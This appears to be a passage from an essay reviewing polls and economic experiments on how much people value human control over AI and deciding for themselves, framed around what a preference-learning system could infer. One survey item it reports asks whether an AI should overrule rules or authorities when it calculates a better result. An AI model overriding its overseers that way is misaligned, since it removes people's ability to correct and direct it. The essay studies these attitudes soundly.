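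None of the three statements mentioned a tradeoff, which limits what a learner can infer from agreement. Suppose that 95% of people with an aversion to lost control would agree that powerful AI needs an off switch, and that 80% of people without the aversion would agree too, because a switch sounds like a sensible precaution. If a learner starts at even odds that someone has the aversion, her agreement should raise that probability only to 0.95/(0.95 + 0.80), or about 54%. These figures are hypothetical, but any statement that nearly everyone has some reason to accept will have the same weakness. The learner also can't tell from agreement how large w is, because the respondent gives up nothing by agreeing.

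The AI Policy Institute did mention objections in other questions, whose full wording is in its *AI Toplines* (2026). One question was about a proposal for shared international safety standards. In the question, supporters cited the loss of human control among other risks, and opponents warned that the standards could slow American progress while China carried on without restrictions. The proposal had 55% support, with 26% opposed. A bill requiring safety tests before release had 71% support, even though the question mentioned slower innovation and too much government control. These policies differ from the off switch, so we can't attribute the whole gap in support to the objections. But most respondents still supported both safeguards when the questions mentioned some drawbacks.

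However, the institute overstates how far it tested this. It says in its report that its central questions present regulation "with the counterargument attached". But its best-known result, 78% for mandatory safeguards against 8% for no regulation, came from a question that describes the two policies without mentioning delay, expense or lost benefits.

Mentioning a benefit can move opinion the other way. In Slingshot Strategies' *Focus Poll* (2026), people were sceptical when interviewers asked what they thought about AI in war. When the pollster instead described the US military's claim that it had used AI to identify over 2,000 targets in Iran faster than would have been possible without it, more respondents supported that use than opposed it. The second question was both more specific and more favourable, so either change could have caused the shift.

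### Answers that depend on the alternative

The AI Policy Institute also asked respondents about banning data centres, the buildings full of computers that run AI, in their own communities. When the alternative was to allow them with no AI-specific rules, 57% chose a ban. When the alternative was to allow them with safeguards, which could include safety requirements and help for displaced workers, 38% did. Offering safeguards reduced support even more for a temporary ban on building AI more powerful than today's. Respondents preferred that ban to no regulation by 63% to 17%, but preferred mandatory safeguards to the ban by 66% to 21%.

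People who answer like this may have consistent preferences. Someone who ranks safeguards first, a ban second and no rules third will choose a ban over no rules, but safeguards over a ban. A learner given only her first answer might infer that she wants a ban, although she would prefer development to continue with safeguards.

The Bradley-Terry model, which developers use to turn comparisons into scores, fits the answers about more powerful AI well. Among decided voters, people preferred safeguards to the ban by 66 to 21, or about 3.1 to 1, and the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17, or about 3.7 to 1. Under the model these odds multiply, so it predicts that voters would prefer safeguards to no regulation by about 11.6 to 1, which is 92% of the vote, and the actual share was 91%.

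For data centres, the same calculation predicts that safeguards would beat no rules with 77% of the vote, but they won 92%. This is probably because the two options involve the same building and differ only in its rules, so nearly everyone picks the safer one. A ban raises other issues on which people disagree. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pollsters offered opponents of a local data centre three possible reasons, and 72% chose electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. A learner that treated opposition to data centres as opposition to AI power would mostly be learning about people's concern over electricity costs.

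### Sponsors and unsettled opinions

Two of the most striking results come from organisations that want to influence AI policy or the debate around it. The Future of Life Institute concluded that the public's preference for strong oversight signals "a clear mandate" for policymakers. The institute described superhuman AI to respondents before asking about it. The description included planning that could "outmaneuver human organizations", as well as the technology's benefits and the fact that it was controversial, but respondents who had never thought about superhuman AI would have got most of their idea of it from the survey's sponsor.

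The AI Policy Institute wrote its own questionnaire and recruited people from online panels that anyone can join. It reports that in 2023 it had the polling company YouGov repeat some of its questions, and that the results were close. This is some evidence that its panels are sound, but it can't reveal bias in the wording, because YouGov used the same wording.

Campaigners use the same language. Engagious (2026) tested messages about AI risk in August 2026 and recommended a pro-safeguards narrative that ends with government measures, including a "kill switch" to turn off AI in a crisis. If campaigns spread that phrase, later polls about off switches will partly measure the campaigns' success.

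Sponsorship is unlikely to explain the majorities, though, because pollsters with less obvious stakes get similar ones. The Associated Press-NORC result of about 8 in 10 is close to the institute's. *Ensuring the Consent of the Governed* (Sargent, Scott and Caridi-Doyle, 2026) reports a survey of 2,000 US adults in March and April 2025, in which 78% rated the importance of safety monitoring and oversight of the most capable AI systems at 6 or more out of 10, and 48% rated it 10.

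Opinions were much less clear when Sargent and his co-authors asked whom people would trust most to manage and operate such systems. The most common answer was "None of the above". The researchers take this to mean that many Americans have not yet formed a view. Some respondents may instead have distrusted everyone on the list, or wanted nobody to run these systems.

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) has better evidence on how settled opinions are. The centre interviewed 1,241 US adults in February and March 2026 and again in June and July. It did not ask about human control, but it measured how closely people's answers to other questions matched across the two interviews. The correlation, where 1 is a perfect match, was 0.64 for AI's expected impact on the country and 0.55 for support for local data centres. A correlation of 0.55 means that people's first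 answers about data centres accounted for only about 30% of the variation in their second answers. Some people had changed their minds, since opposition across the full samples rose from 49% to 61%. Others may just have given a different answer on a different day. A learner relying on a single survey would need to allow for both.

Party politics can also change what people say about AI. The Rutgers researchers found that in late 2024, 56% of Democrats and 45% of Republicans had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, 44% of Democrats and 56% of Republicans did. Overall confidence barely moved, so the change was probably a response to politics more than to new knowledge of the technology. The parties differed much less on strict regulation, which 62% of Democrats and 57% of Republicans supported. This suggests that people's wish for outside control of AI is steadier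 than their trust in it.

The Clearer Thinking study also suggests that concern about AI isn't just a product of what pollsters tell people. It gave half its participants a one-sentence definition of each concern and gave the other half a longer description with examples. On a scale from 0 to 4, average concern was only 0.14 higher with the longer descriptions, a difference that could easily have been due to chance.

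### AI power, human control and harm

An aversion to AI holding power, an aversion to people losing control and a fear of harm would each restrain an AI in different situations, but many surveys mix them. Clearer Thinking defined superintelligence as AI that gains the power to shape civilisation, "potentially in ways harmful to humanity", so a worried respondent could have been thinking of either the power or the harm. Its definition of ceding control describes people having less agency and less say over the future, and mentions no other harm. That definition would also cover a gradual loss of control to many ordinary systems.

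The off-switch question does not specify who would control the switch, which could be a single company or an elected government. In Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026), a survey of 1,690 US adults on 18 and 19 June 2026, 49% thought the government should generally have the final say when it disagrees with AI companies about safety. Only 16% would leave it to the companies, and 35% chose neither. People who agree that humans should control AI may therefore disagree strongly about which humans should do so.

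Surveys show that people also object to other people gaining power through AI, at least as clearly as they show fear of AI itself. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, 65% thought that the concentration of power in whoever creates superhuman AI was a good reason not to develop it, almost the same share as for AI becoming uncontrollable. The Clearer Thinking participants ranked authoritarian use of AI and concentration of power above ceding control to AI itself. In May, CBS News (2026) found that 78% of US adults thought AI companies were trying to encourage AI's use to give themselves more power. The CBS result shows a belief about companies' motives, not an objection, but the other two suggest that a system learning from people's preferences would have some evidence against helping a small group dominate everyone else, even if the AI were perfectly obedient.

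A preference learner may have trouble separating these attitudes, because people who worry about one thing tend to worry about the rest. In the Clearer Thinking study, answers about all 16 concerns were positively correlated, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation. A person's reported worry about losing control therefore partly reflects her general unease about AI, which also affects her answers about plagiarism and low-quality content. If that unease faded because AI became more reliable, the learner could easily infer that she no longer minded losing control.

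The Future of Life Institute's results have a similar pattern. Among people who knew more about what AI can do, 77% rated loss of control as a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 52% of those who knew least. But they were also more likely to rate curing diseases as a good reason to build expert-level AI, by 91% to 68%. Better-informed people may simply have firmer opinions in both directions, so the 25-point gap is weak evidence that knowledge makes people care more about control.

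### Objections to an AI that performs well

To find out whether people object to losing control in itself, a pollster would have to rule out every bad result they might expect from losing it. A few questions rule out some of these results. Quinnipiac University interviewed 1,397 US adults by telephone between 19 and 23 March 2026 and asked whom they would rely on to read medical scans if an AI tool were proven more accurate than a human. Of those interviewed, 81% wanted both, 14% wanted only the human and 3% wanted only the AI.

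The 81% who wanted both may have no intrinsic objection to AI reading scans. Two readers can catch different mistakes, so using both might give the best results even when one is better. The 14% who wanted only a human may have been willing to give up accuracy, or they may not have believed that the AI was more accurate. In the same poll, 76% said they could trust information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever, and a Quinnipiac computer scientist attributed the scan results to lack of trust. Reading a scan is also a poor example of control, since most patients have as little say over the radiologist's conclusion as over the machine's.

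IE University's *European Tech Insights 2025* (2025) found an even stronger preference, with 90% of Europeans saying they would choose a human boss over a "flawless AI". The survey covered over 3,000 adults in ten countries in October 2025, according to IE University's *Europe Tilts East*. Fear of bad decisions shouldn't explain a preference over a flawless AI, but respondents may have wanted warmth or understanding that they didn't think even a flawless machine could offer. Quinnipiac found a similar reluctance without assuming the AI was flawless, as 80% of Americans would be unwilling to take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor. In both surveys, the worker would take orders whether the boss was a human or an AI, so if these answers reveal an intrinsic aversion, it is to a machine having power over people. That aversion need not extend to losing control to another person.

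The Collective Intelligence Project came closest to asking about an AI that governs well without permission. Only 28% of its participants thought an AI should overrule existing rules or authorities when it calculates that the result would be better. Those who did not agree may value the authority of human institutions for its own sake. They may also object because the AI's calculation could be wrong, which would be an instrumental reason.

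Some objections to AI don't mention bad results. In the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026), 59.4% of Americans at least somewhat agreed that using AI in science and technology would "cross boundaries that should not be crossed". This sounds like an objection of principle, although respondents had to decide for themselves which boundaries were at stake and why they mattered. Only 39.7% agreed that AI would let people control nature in ways they shouldn't, and neither statement is about whether people or AI would be in charge.

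A better question might describe two towns in which an AI runs public services equally well for fifty years, but residents can vote to remove it in only one town. Asking people which town they would choose, and how much extra tax they would pay to live there, would give a learner some idea of w. But people who said they would pay for the vote might still be insuring themselves against a failure that the pollster had told them would never happen, and they wouldn't be spending real money.

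## Experiments on the value of deciding for oneself

In experiments by economists and psychologists, people have paid real money to make a decision themselves. The amount they paid, called the control premium, is evidence that they value deciding for its own sake only if they had nothing else to gain by it. Most of the effort in designing these experiments therefore goes into removing other gains.

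### Other reasons to keep a decision

Suppose a man picks his own investments and earns less than an adviser would have earned for him. He may enjoy being in charge, but he may also have thought he was the better investor, suspected the adviser was working for a bank, or disliked a gamble whose odds he couldn't judge. A system learning his preferences would attribute the whole shortfall to a love of control if it assumed he knew the adviser would do better.

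Evidence from people's jobs is ambiguous in the same way. Entrepreneurs and scientists seem to accept lower pay than they could get elsewhere, and some economists attribute this to the autonomy their work gives them. Freundt, Herz and Kopp, in *Choosing (not) to choose* (2026), object that an unexplained gap in pay may come from something researchers measured badly or left out. They think surveys can't settle the matter either, because respondents who say they value choosing may be thinking of its practical benefits.

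*The Control Premium* (Owens, Grossman and Fackler, 2014) accounted for overconfidence by comparing people's bets with their own estimates of the chances. In the experiment, as summarised in *The intrinsic value of choice* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2017), participants could bet either that they would answer a quiz question correctly or that a partner would. Based on their stated estimates, they should have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time, but they did so 64.9% of the time. On average they gave up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings. This result depends on the estimates being honest. Someone who privately thought she had a 70% chance, but modestly reported 60%, would look as though she was paying for control.

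### Pricing the same gambles twice

Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2013), in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, avoided asking people what they believed. Participants played in pairs. One player, the principal, started with the right to make a decision and could pass that right to the other, the agent. Whoever then held the right chose between two projects and decided how much effort to put in. Effort cost money and set the chance of success, so an effort of 40 meant a 40% chance. In most rounds, one project paid the principal more and the other paid the agent more.

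The experiment had four steps:

1. The agent recorded the project and effort he would choose if he got the decision.
2. Without seeing this, the principal set the lowest effort she would accept from him. He got the decision if his effort was at least that high, and otherwise she kept it.
3. The principal recorded the project and effort she would choose if she kept the decision.
4. Later, the researchers turned her answers into two gambles and asked her what each was worth, without telling her where the gambles came from.

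The second step finds the point at which she doesn't mind who decides, because she has a reason to set the minimum exactly there. If she set it higher, she would sometimes keep a decision she would rather have given away, and if she set it lower, she would sometimes lose one she wanted to keep. The best minimum doesn't depend on how hard she expects the agent to work, just as the lowest price a seller should accept for her house doesn't depend on what she expects buyers to offer.

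In an example from Bartling and colleagues, a successful project pays the principal 220 points if it is the one she prefers and 190 if it is the agent's, and a failure pays her 100. If she keeps the decision, she would put in an effort of 50, which costs her 25 points, so she has an even chance of 195 or 75 points. She sets the agent's minimum effort at 40. If she gives the decision to an agent who works exactly that hard, she has a 40% chance of 190 points and a 60% chance of 100, with nothing deducted because the agent pays for his own effort. By setting the minimum at 40, she shows that she finds these two situations equally good.

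In the fourth step she sees both as plain gambles, shuffled among eighteen others from the other rounds. For each one she states the smallest certain payment she would take instead. A computer then draws a random offer, and she receives it if it is at least as high as her figure and plays the gamble if it isn't, so she does best by answering truthfully. Suppose she answers 120 for the gamble from keeping the decision and 132 for the gamble from giving it away. She was indifferent between them in the game, so holding the decision must have been worth the missing 12 points:

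value of the gamble from keeping + value of holding the decision = value of the gamble from delegating

Her attitude to risk affects both prices, so it can't be mistaken for a love of control. The gambles also pay another participant what the agent would have received, so any generosity or envy she feels can't be mistaken for it either.

On average, the 69 principals valued the gambles from delegating 16.7% more than the gambles from keeping control. About 83% of them put a positive value on making the decision themselves and 16% a negative one, and the average was positive in all ten rounds. Five rounds were copies of the other five with every payoff and cost doubled, and this value roughly doubled in them too. People therefore behaved as if the value of control were proportional to the stakes. They also valued control more when the agent's interests were closer to their own, which is the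 opposite of what one would expect if they wanted it as a form of power over an opponent.

The sums were small. In *On the Roots of the Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020) used data from the journal version of the study (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) and put the average premium at 27 points, or about 1.60 Swiss francs at the experiment's exchange rate.

In about 16% of cases the principal set the agent's minimum at the lowest level the rules allowed. Some of these principals might have paid to avoid making the decision, but the experiment could not record that, which would make the average too high. Bartling and colleagues checked this with a separate treatment and found hardly any wish to avoid deciding. A harder problem is that a principal who delegates also becomes subject to the agent's choices. The premium therefore combines the pleasure of deciding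 with the displeasure of having somebody else decide, and Bartling and colleagues say their experiment can't separate the two.

### Choosing between equally good options

Freundt and colleagues use a simpler method. They first find two options that a person likes equally and then ask what she would pay to be the one who picks. Whoever picks, the result is equally good for her.

Their options were gambles. Gamble A gave a 25% chance of 600 points and a 75% chance of 1,600, or 1,350 on average. Gamble B gave an even chance of 600 points or a larger prize, which the researchers varied. A person who cares only about average winnings likes the two equally when the prize is 2,100, while a cautious person needs a bigger prize. Each participant chose between A and B ten times. After each choice, an algorithm set the next prize to give as much information as possible about which prize would make her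 like the gambles equally and how consistently she was choosing.

The participant then faced gamble A and the version of B that she valued equally. In ten more decisions, she could either choose between them herself at a stated price or leave the choice to an anonymous participant for free. Some prices were negative, meaning she received a bonus for choosing. The anonymous participant earned a fixed fee whatever happened.

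Across 1,422 people recruited online, the average willingness to pay to choose for oneself was 67 points, or 5.0% of the gamble's expected value. Of these people, 53.8% would pay to choose, giving up 184 points (14%) on average. Another 19.1% would pay nothing either way, and the remaining 27.1% would pay an average of 119 points (9%) to have somebody else choose. The median over everyone was only 12 points, less than 1% of the expected value, so people with a strong preference for choosing raise the average considerably.

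A preference for one of the gambles doesn't seem to explain these figures. Of the 743 participants who made the choice themselves, 49.3% took A and 50.7% took B. Participants whose version of B had a larger prize were no more likely to pick it, which suggests that the even split wasn't hiding strong preferences in opposite directions. The half of the sample whose earlier answers were most consistent paid an average premium of 5.6%, although the researchers estimate that these people could have gained less than 1% by choosing well. Distrust doesn't seem to explain the figures either, since people who said they trusted others paid about as much as people who didn't. The researchers left out 370 people whose point of indifference they could not find.

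About 120 students in a laboratory at the University of Fribourg also showed the preference when playing for several times as much money. Their average was 43 points and the median was zero. Of these students, 45.5% would pay to choose and 22.8% would pay not to.

Freundt and colleagues suggest that their premium is lower than earlier ones because they removed more of the practical advantages of deciding. The decisions also differed, since Bartling's principals ran a project that affected another person's earnings, while Freundt's participants chose between two gambles they liked equally. Perhaps surprisingly, some of them still paid to make that choice.

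### People who would rather not choose

More than a quarter of Freundt's online participants would pay to avoid a choice that could not hurt them. They may have wanted to avoid responsibility. *Deciding for others alters metacognition leading to responsibility aversion* (2026) treats a person's attitude to delegation as a balance between dislike of giving up control and relief at no longer answering for the outcome. Somebody who hates blaming herself for a bad draw may be glad to let a stranger pick the gamble. *Formalizing the fundamental Faustian bargain* (2022) points out that people also routinely hand decisions to employers and governments in return for security, and that psychologists have not properly reconciled this with the evidence that people value choice.

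Another explanation, unrelated to autonomy, is that some people like to leave a choice between similar options to chance. Freundt and colleagues cite an experiment by Agranov and Ortoleva in which 29% of participants would pay to do this, close to the 27.1% in their own experiment. That 27.1% may have treated the anonymous stranger's choice as a coin flip. Likewise, those who paid to choose may just have disliked leaving things to chance. Freundt and colleagues accept that they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

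### Strangers, coins and computer programs

The researchers repeated the experiment with a real coin toss in place of the stranger. The average premium among 195 participants fell from 67 points to 33, and 46.7% would still pay to choose. Both versions involved chance, so a dislike of chance alone would not obviously explain why people paid twice as much to keep the choice from a person as from a coin. But the coin result is fragile, because the average among the 97 most consistent participants was only 15 points, and the true average could easily be zero.

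Ferreira and colleagues tried to separate three possible motives in Bartling's original game. A principal might want independence, meaning that no other person's decision affects her. She might want power over somebody else's earnings. Or she might want self-reliance, the satisfaction of carrying out her own decision whether or not anyone else is involved. The researchers ran three versions of the game with 274 principals in France and Japan. In one, the agent was a person. In another, a simple computer program made the agent's decisions, but a passive human received the agent's earnings. In the last, the principal faced the program alone. The principals knew that the program always chose the project that was better for the agent's side and set its effort at random.

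The average value of keeping the decision, in points, follows from their estimates:

| Who would decide instead | France | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Another person | 41 | 19 |
| A program, with a person receiving the agent's earnings | 42 | 31 |
| A program, with no other person involved | 37 | 41 |

The middle row adds somebody whose earnings the principal can affect, so its difference from the bottom row measures the desire for power. The top row puts a person in charge of the agent's decisions, so its difference from the middle row measures the desire for independence. In France, neither difference was distinguishable from zero. In Japan, both were negative, though the evidence for this was weak. The bottom row consists only of self-reliance, which was large in both countries.

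What a preference learner would infer depends on why people value deciding for themselves. If people mind only when another agent gets to decide for them, their behaviour is evidence of something like Pettit's objection to having a master. If they want to carry out their own decisions, they also lose something when nobody gains power over them, as with automated courts and lenders that no one can overrule. The learned aversion would then cover more of the ways people could lose control.

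Self-reliance may not fully explain why people value deciding for themselves. Ferreira and colleagues estimate the value of independence and power by subtracting between versions of the experiment, but they count everything left in the last version as self-reliance. If Bartling's method overstates the value of control in every version, perhaps because the game is complicated, the excess is counted as self-reliance too. They did adjust for participants' gender, reasoning ability, field of study, aversion to losses and illusions of control, and extra treatments found no sign that principals were paying to escape randomness. However, Ferreira and colleagues report that Neri and Rommeswinkel, using a different design, found that independence mattered but power and freedom of choice did not. The premium also halved in Freundt's coin treatment, which suggests that many people care whether a person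 would be deciding for them.

### Paying for control knowingly

Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues asked whether people realise how much money they give up to stay in control. In their experiment, 50 people chose between pairs of coloured shapes. In half the rounds the right shape won £10, and in the other half the wrong shape lost £10. Participants first practised for 120 rounds, looking for any rule that would help them pick the right shape. There was none, so they were right half the time and could expect to win £5 on average in a round with a prize. They could then hand each choice to an adviser with a stated success rate and fee. Participants knew that the advisers were computer algorithms.

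Handing over the choice would have paid better in half the rounds, but participants did so in only 29%. They kept the choice 47% of the time when an adviser would have paid better in the rounds with prizes, but gave it away only 5% of the time when they were better off choosing for themselves. An adviser had to be worth about £8.15 before the average participant became as likely to delegate as not. Participants thought they were right 57% of the time, and allowing for this overconfidence leaves a premium of £2.50 for keeping the choice. The premium was £3.53 for losses, so the prospect of a loss did not make people more willing to delegate.

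A premium of £2.50 on a choice worth £5 is far larger than Freundt's 5%. But it is an estimate of the point at which people would switch, and they actually gave up an average of 71p a round. The task may also have encouraged people to keep choosing for themselves. They had spent 120 rounds searching for a pattern, and some may have wanted to test a theory. Delegating also left them with nothing to do but watch a screen for a few seconds. The use of algorithms as advisers probably doesn't explain the premium. *The Intrinsic Value of Control* (Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot, 2016), an earlier draft, reports results from two smaller groups who were told that the advisers were other participants. Before allowing for overconfidence, their premiums were £2.53 and £4.00, against £3.15 in the published study.

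The evidence that people paid knowingly comes from the end of the study, when the researchers asked participants how often they had made the right decision about whether to delegate. On average, their estimates were close to the truth. This suggests that people knew, but doesn't establish that each person did. Participants' estimates correlated moderately with their actual records in the rounds with losses (0.38) and more weakly in the rounds with prizes. Someone can also know that she got a quarter of these decisions wrong without knowing that nearly all her errors were in the same direction. It therefore remains partly open whether participants were expressing a value or making a mistake.

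### Why questionnaires do not predict the payments

If the premium reflects a stable trait, one would expect people who pay for control to say they want it. Freundt and colleagues gave 791 of their participants four standard psychological questionnaires, which covered locus of control (whether people think their own actions determine what happens to them), autonomy in daily life, confidence in their ability to cope, and desire for control. They also used a World Values Survey question about how much freedom and control people felt they had. The correlations with willingness to pay ranged from 0.01 to 0.06, and none was distinguishable from zero. The draft by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues also reports a locus-of-control scale and several other questionnaires, none of which explained who delegated.

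Freundt and colleagues think the main reason is that the questionnaires measure how much control people feel they have, while their experiment measures how much they want. A prisoner has little control over his life and may want it badly, while a company director may have plenty and be happy to give some away. They also think the two could be linked in either direction. People who feel in control may value choices more because they expect to use them well, but people who have been denied choices may also want them more, and these effects could cancel out.

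This explanation fits most of the measures, but it is less convincing for the desire-for-control questionnaire, which asks about wanting control as well as having it. Its correlation with willingness to pay was 0.06. Noise in both measures could have hidden a stronger link, and Freundt and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's stated attitudes are often only weakly related to what they do for money. But suppose that 50% of the variation in payments and 80% of the variation in questionnaire scores reflects lasting differences between people. A true correlation of 0.3 would then appear as 0.3 × √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.19, and the data are hard to reconcile with anything much above 0.12. The two measures probably capture different things, since a woman who wants a say in where she lives and how she does her job may not care who picks her gamble.

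A learner that combines what people say with what they do would need to allow for this. If it assumes that a questionnaire and a set of payments both measure one underlying wish for control, it will treat their disagreement as error in one or both, when each may accurately measure a different wish. It would also be risky to use these premiums to confirm what people tell pollsters about controlling AI, because none of the experiments compared the two.

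### From a choice of gamble to a learned preference

A learner with this evidence could reasonably conclude that many people value deciding for its own sake, that most don't value it very highly when little is at stake, and that a substantial minority would rather not decide. Treating everyone according to the average would serve many of them badly. Suppose an assistant could raise the expected payout by 10% by choosing everyone's gamble for them. If it relied on the average premium of 5%, it would choose for everyone. But half of the participants who would pay to choose would pay at least 136 points, which is also about 10% of the expected value, so roughly 27% of the sample would refuse the offer or find it barely acceptable. By asking each person, the assistant could satisfy both these participants and those who would gladly accept.

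The figures are an even weaker guide to how much people would mind losing control of their lives or their institutions. Freundt and colleagues note that their method measures the value of one extra decision to people who already make many. If autonomy is like most goods, an extra unit is worth less to people who have plenty, so the last few decisions left to a person could be worth far more to her than 5% of what is at stake. When Bartling and colleagues doubled the stakes, the premium grew in proportion, but even the doubled payoffs were tiny compared with what is at stake in a career or a government.

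Participants in these experiments were also asked whether to give up a decision. They could keep it if they paid enough, and if they gave it up, they lost only that one choice and got the next one back a moment later. Freundt and colleagues point out that their method measures what people want when they have the option of delegating, and that someone might be better off if another person simply chose for her and the question of delegating never came up. It is at least as possible that people would mind more if the decision were taken without their consent, or if they could not get it back.

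## When people hand decisions to machines

Someone who refuses to let an AI make a decision may dislike AI, or may dislike handing the decision to anyone. A system that learns preferences from people has to distinguish the two, because a dislike of AI counts only against putting a machine in charge, while a wish to decide for oneself also counts against putting another person in charge.

*Delegating in the Age of AI* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf, 2025) reports two laboratory experiments with real payments, one on hiring and one on forecasting. Participants could hand decisions to an AI agent and, separately, to a human one. They delegated too little to both, even when they knew that the agents performed better than they did, but they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the human.

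Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf suggest that much apparent distrust of AI may be a general preference for deciding for oneself. If dislike of AI had been the main obstacle to delegating, participants would have preferred the human delegate. Their result is better evidence that the reluctance isn't specific to AI than that it comes from a love of autonomy. People who hear that an agent does better may still think they are an exception, and they would then keep the decision whether the agent was a human or an AI.

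It is also unclear why participants preferred the AI. They may have thought it more accurate or minded being subject to another person's judgement. Freundt's comparison of a stranger with a coin fits the second explanation, but Ferreira's comparison of a person with a computer program does not.

*Measuring Preferences for Algorithms* (Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf) also proposes putting a price on the reluctance by varying how much people earn for ceding control to an algorithm. This price combines dislike of the algorithm with the wish to decide for oneself. If a woman wants 40p to let an algorithm choose for her, but would also want 40p to let another person choose, her price is no evidence that she dislikes algorithms in particular.

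Other evidence seems to point the opposite way. In *On Preferring People to Algorithms*, Kaiser, Sunstein and Reisch (2025) asked nationally representative samples in six countries whether a human or an algorithm should decide in each of ten scenarios, most of them involving serious risks. In every country a strong majority preferred the human. But neither option let respondents decide for themselves, so the results don't show how much people would mind giving up a decision of their own.

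### Algorithm aversion and algorithm appreciation

Psychologists use the term algorithm aversion for people's reluctance to rely on an algorithm even when it does better than a human. In an influential 2015 study, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found that people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, although it still outperformed human forecasters. In 2019, Logg, Minson and Moore reported the opposite tendency, which they called algorithm appreciation. People in their studies gave more weight to advice from an algorithm than to advice from a person.

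Schaap and Bosse (2025), in *Beyond algorithm aversion*, review this dispute and attribute much of it to how the studies were designed. In some studies, participants learned more about the human's expertise than about the algorithm's, which favoured the human. People also seem more reluctant to use algorithms for matters of taste or feeling than for problems with a measurable answer. Control may matter too, since Dietvorst and his co-authors later found that people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its answers even slightly.

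Another possible explanation is that people judge imaginary algorithms differently from real ones. Schaap and Bosse cite a working paper by Logg and Schlund that uses this difference to reconcile the two sets of findings. They also cite Himmelstein and Budescu, who found that people's stated preference for human or algorithmic forecasts did not predict whether or how they used the advice. If this holds more widely, a learner should be cautious about survey answers such as those IE University collected on human bosses and flawless AI.

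The largest review of these experiments suggests that aversion exists but is small on average. *Not all AI is created equal* (Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela, 2025) combined 440 effect sizes from 76,142 participants over two decades. The average effect was −0.21, so people responded to AI less favourably by about a fifth of a standard deviation. If responses follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who encountered the AI would respond less favourably than one who encountered the alternative about 56% of the time. The review also found smaller effects in more realistic experiments. Zehnle and colleagues think the resistance is changing rapidly and is often a product of how researchers study it.

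A learner with this evidence shouldn't assume that people have a strong, fixed dislike of AI. It also shouldn't infer that people are happy to give up decisions, because someone can trust a machine's judgement completely and still want to use her own.

### What people want in return for the final say

Schaap and Bosse tested both attitudes at once by separately varying how good an agent's decisions were and how much control it left the user. In their first experiment, 211 British adults imagined investing a tenth of their monthly income through either a human expert or an algorithm. Each had a forecast return of either 3% or 21%, and either left the participant the final say or took the money from her account automatically. Participants rated their preference on a scale from 1 (definitely the human) to 7 (definitely the algorithm).

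The average rating was 3.75, not significantly different from the neutral point of 4. Participants cared much more about returns than about control. Ratings moved 2.4 points towards the algorithm when it offered the higher return, but only 0.5 points when it left participants the final say. If ratings rise linearly with returns, participants valued the final say as much as about 4 percentage points of return (0.5/2.4 × 18) when the algorithm offered it, and about 6 when the human expert did.

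In the second experiment, the researchers gave 210 people £1 each in real money to invest. Participants who picked an agent that left them the final say could press a button to buy or to abort. The higher return again moved ratings by about two points, but control had no detectable effect. The small stakes can't fully explain this, because participants still cared about the difference between the two returns, which was worth only 18p. Some people may have wanted the final say in the imaginary version because it sounded prudent, then found it of little use because they couldn't judge the investment.

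Control mattered much more in the third experiment, in which 210 people imagined using a dating service. A human or an algorithm would pick their date, with an accuracy of either 75% or 95%. Leaving participants the final say over the algorithm's choice moved ratings by 1.7 points, while raising its accuracy by 20 percentage points moved them by 1.3. When only one of the two agents offered the final say, participants preferred that agent, whether it was the human or the algorithm. When both offered the same control, they leaned slightly towards the human. (The paper's abstract gives a total of 841 participants, but the three samples it describes add up to 631.)

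Schaap and Bosse find that the trade-off depends on context, and a learner might conclude that people value autonomy more in love than in finance. However, the final say is also more useful in dating. A woman who knows nothing about shares can't improve on an expert's pick, but she knows whom she finds attractive. If a matchmaker is wrong a quarter of the time, she could use the final say to turn down a bad match. The experiment measured how much she valued control for all reasons combined, so the value she places on control for its own sake could be much smaller.

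McDonald and Gonzalez (2025) tried to account for this practical benefit in *Controllable Complementarity*. In their study, 116 people played a simplified cooking game with an AI partner and earned a bonus for each dish they delivered. The partner came in three versions: one whose priorities players could set, one whose priorities they could see but not change, and one whose priorities were hidden. After three rounds with each version, players chose one for a final round.

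Most players chose the partner they could control, and this preference held after the researchers adjusted for players' scores with each version. Players also rated it more effective and more enjoyable than the partner whose fixed priorities they could see. The difference in ratings was about as large as that associated with delivering one or two more dishes. In three of the game's five kitchens, players tended to make the AI concentrate on one job, although other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez think players wanted a predictable partner and were willing to give up some performance to get one. But some players may not have known which settings scored best. Adjusting for past scores also doesn't rule out that players chose the controllable partner because they hoped to do better next time.

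### Handing over a moral choice

One would expect people to be most reluctant to hand over moral decisions. Earlier research, mostly on imaginary dilemmas, found that people object to machines making such decisions even when the results are good. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) instead gave people a real moral decision and let them pass it on.

In their first experiment, 800 participants, mostly students in Karlsruhe, chose between donating a mosquito net for one child and donating vitamin A supplements for seven children. The researchers carried out the decision for one participant in ten. Before choosing, participants could delegate to another participant or, in other groups, to an AI, and those who delegated would never learn what the delegate chose. When the delegate was an AI, 17% delegated, compared with 6.75% when it was a person. In a second experiment,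 with much larger samples from Germany and the United States, the figures were 27.8% for an AI and 18.3% for a person.

Hüholt and Szech think many people delegated to escape responsibility, and that AI makes this easier because nobody can be sure how good it is at moral decisions. Their second experiment gives some support to this. For some participants the donation was hypothetical, so they had little responsibility to escape. When the donation was real, delegation to the AI was higher (29.7%, against 25.9% when it was hypothetical) and delegation to a person was lower (15.9% against 20.7%). People who could delegate to the AI also rated its moral abilities slightly higher when the donation was real (2.81 out of 5 against 2.63), while people who could delegate only to a person gave the AI the same rating in both cases. This suggests that some participants convinced themselves to trust the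 AI because they wanted to avoid making the decision.

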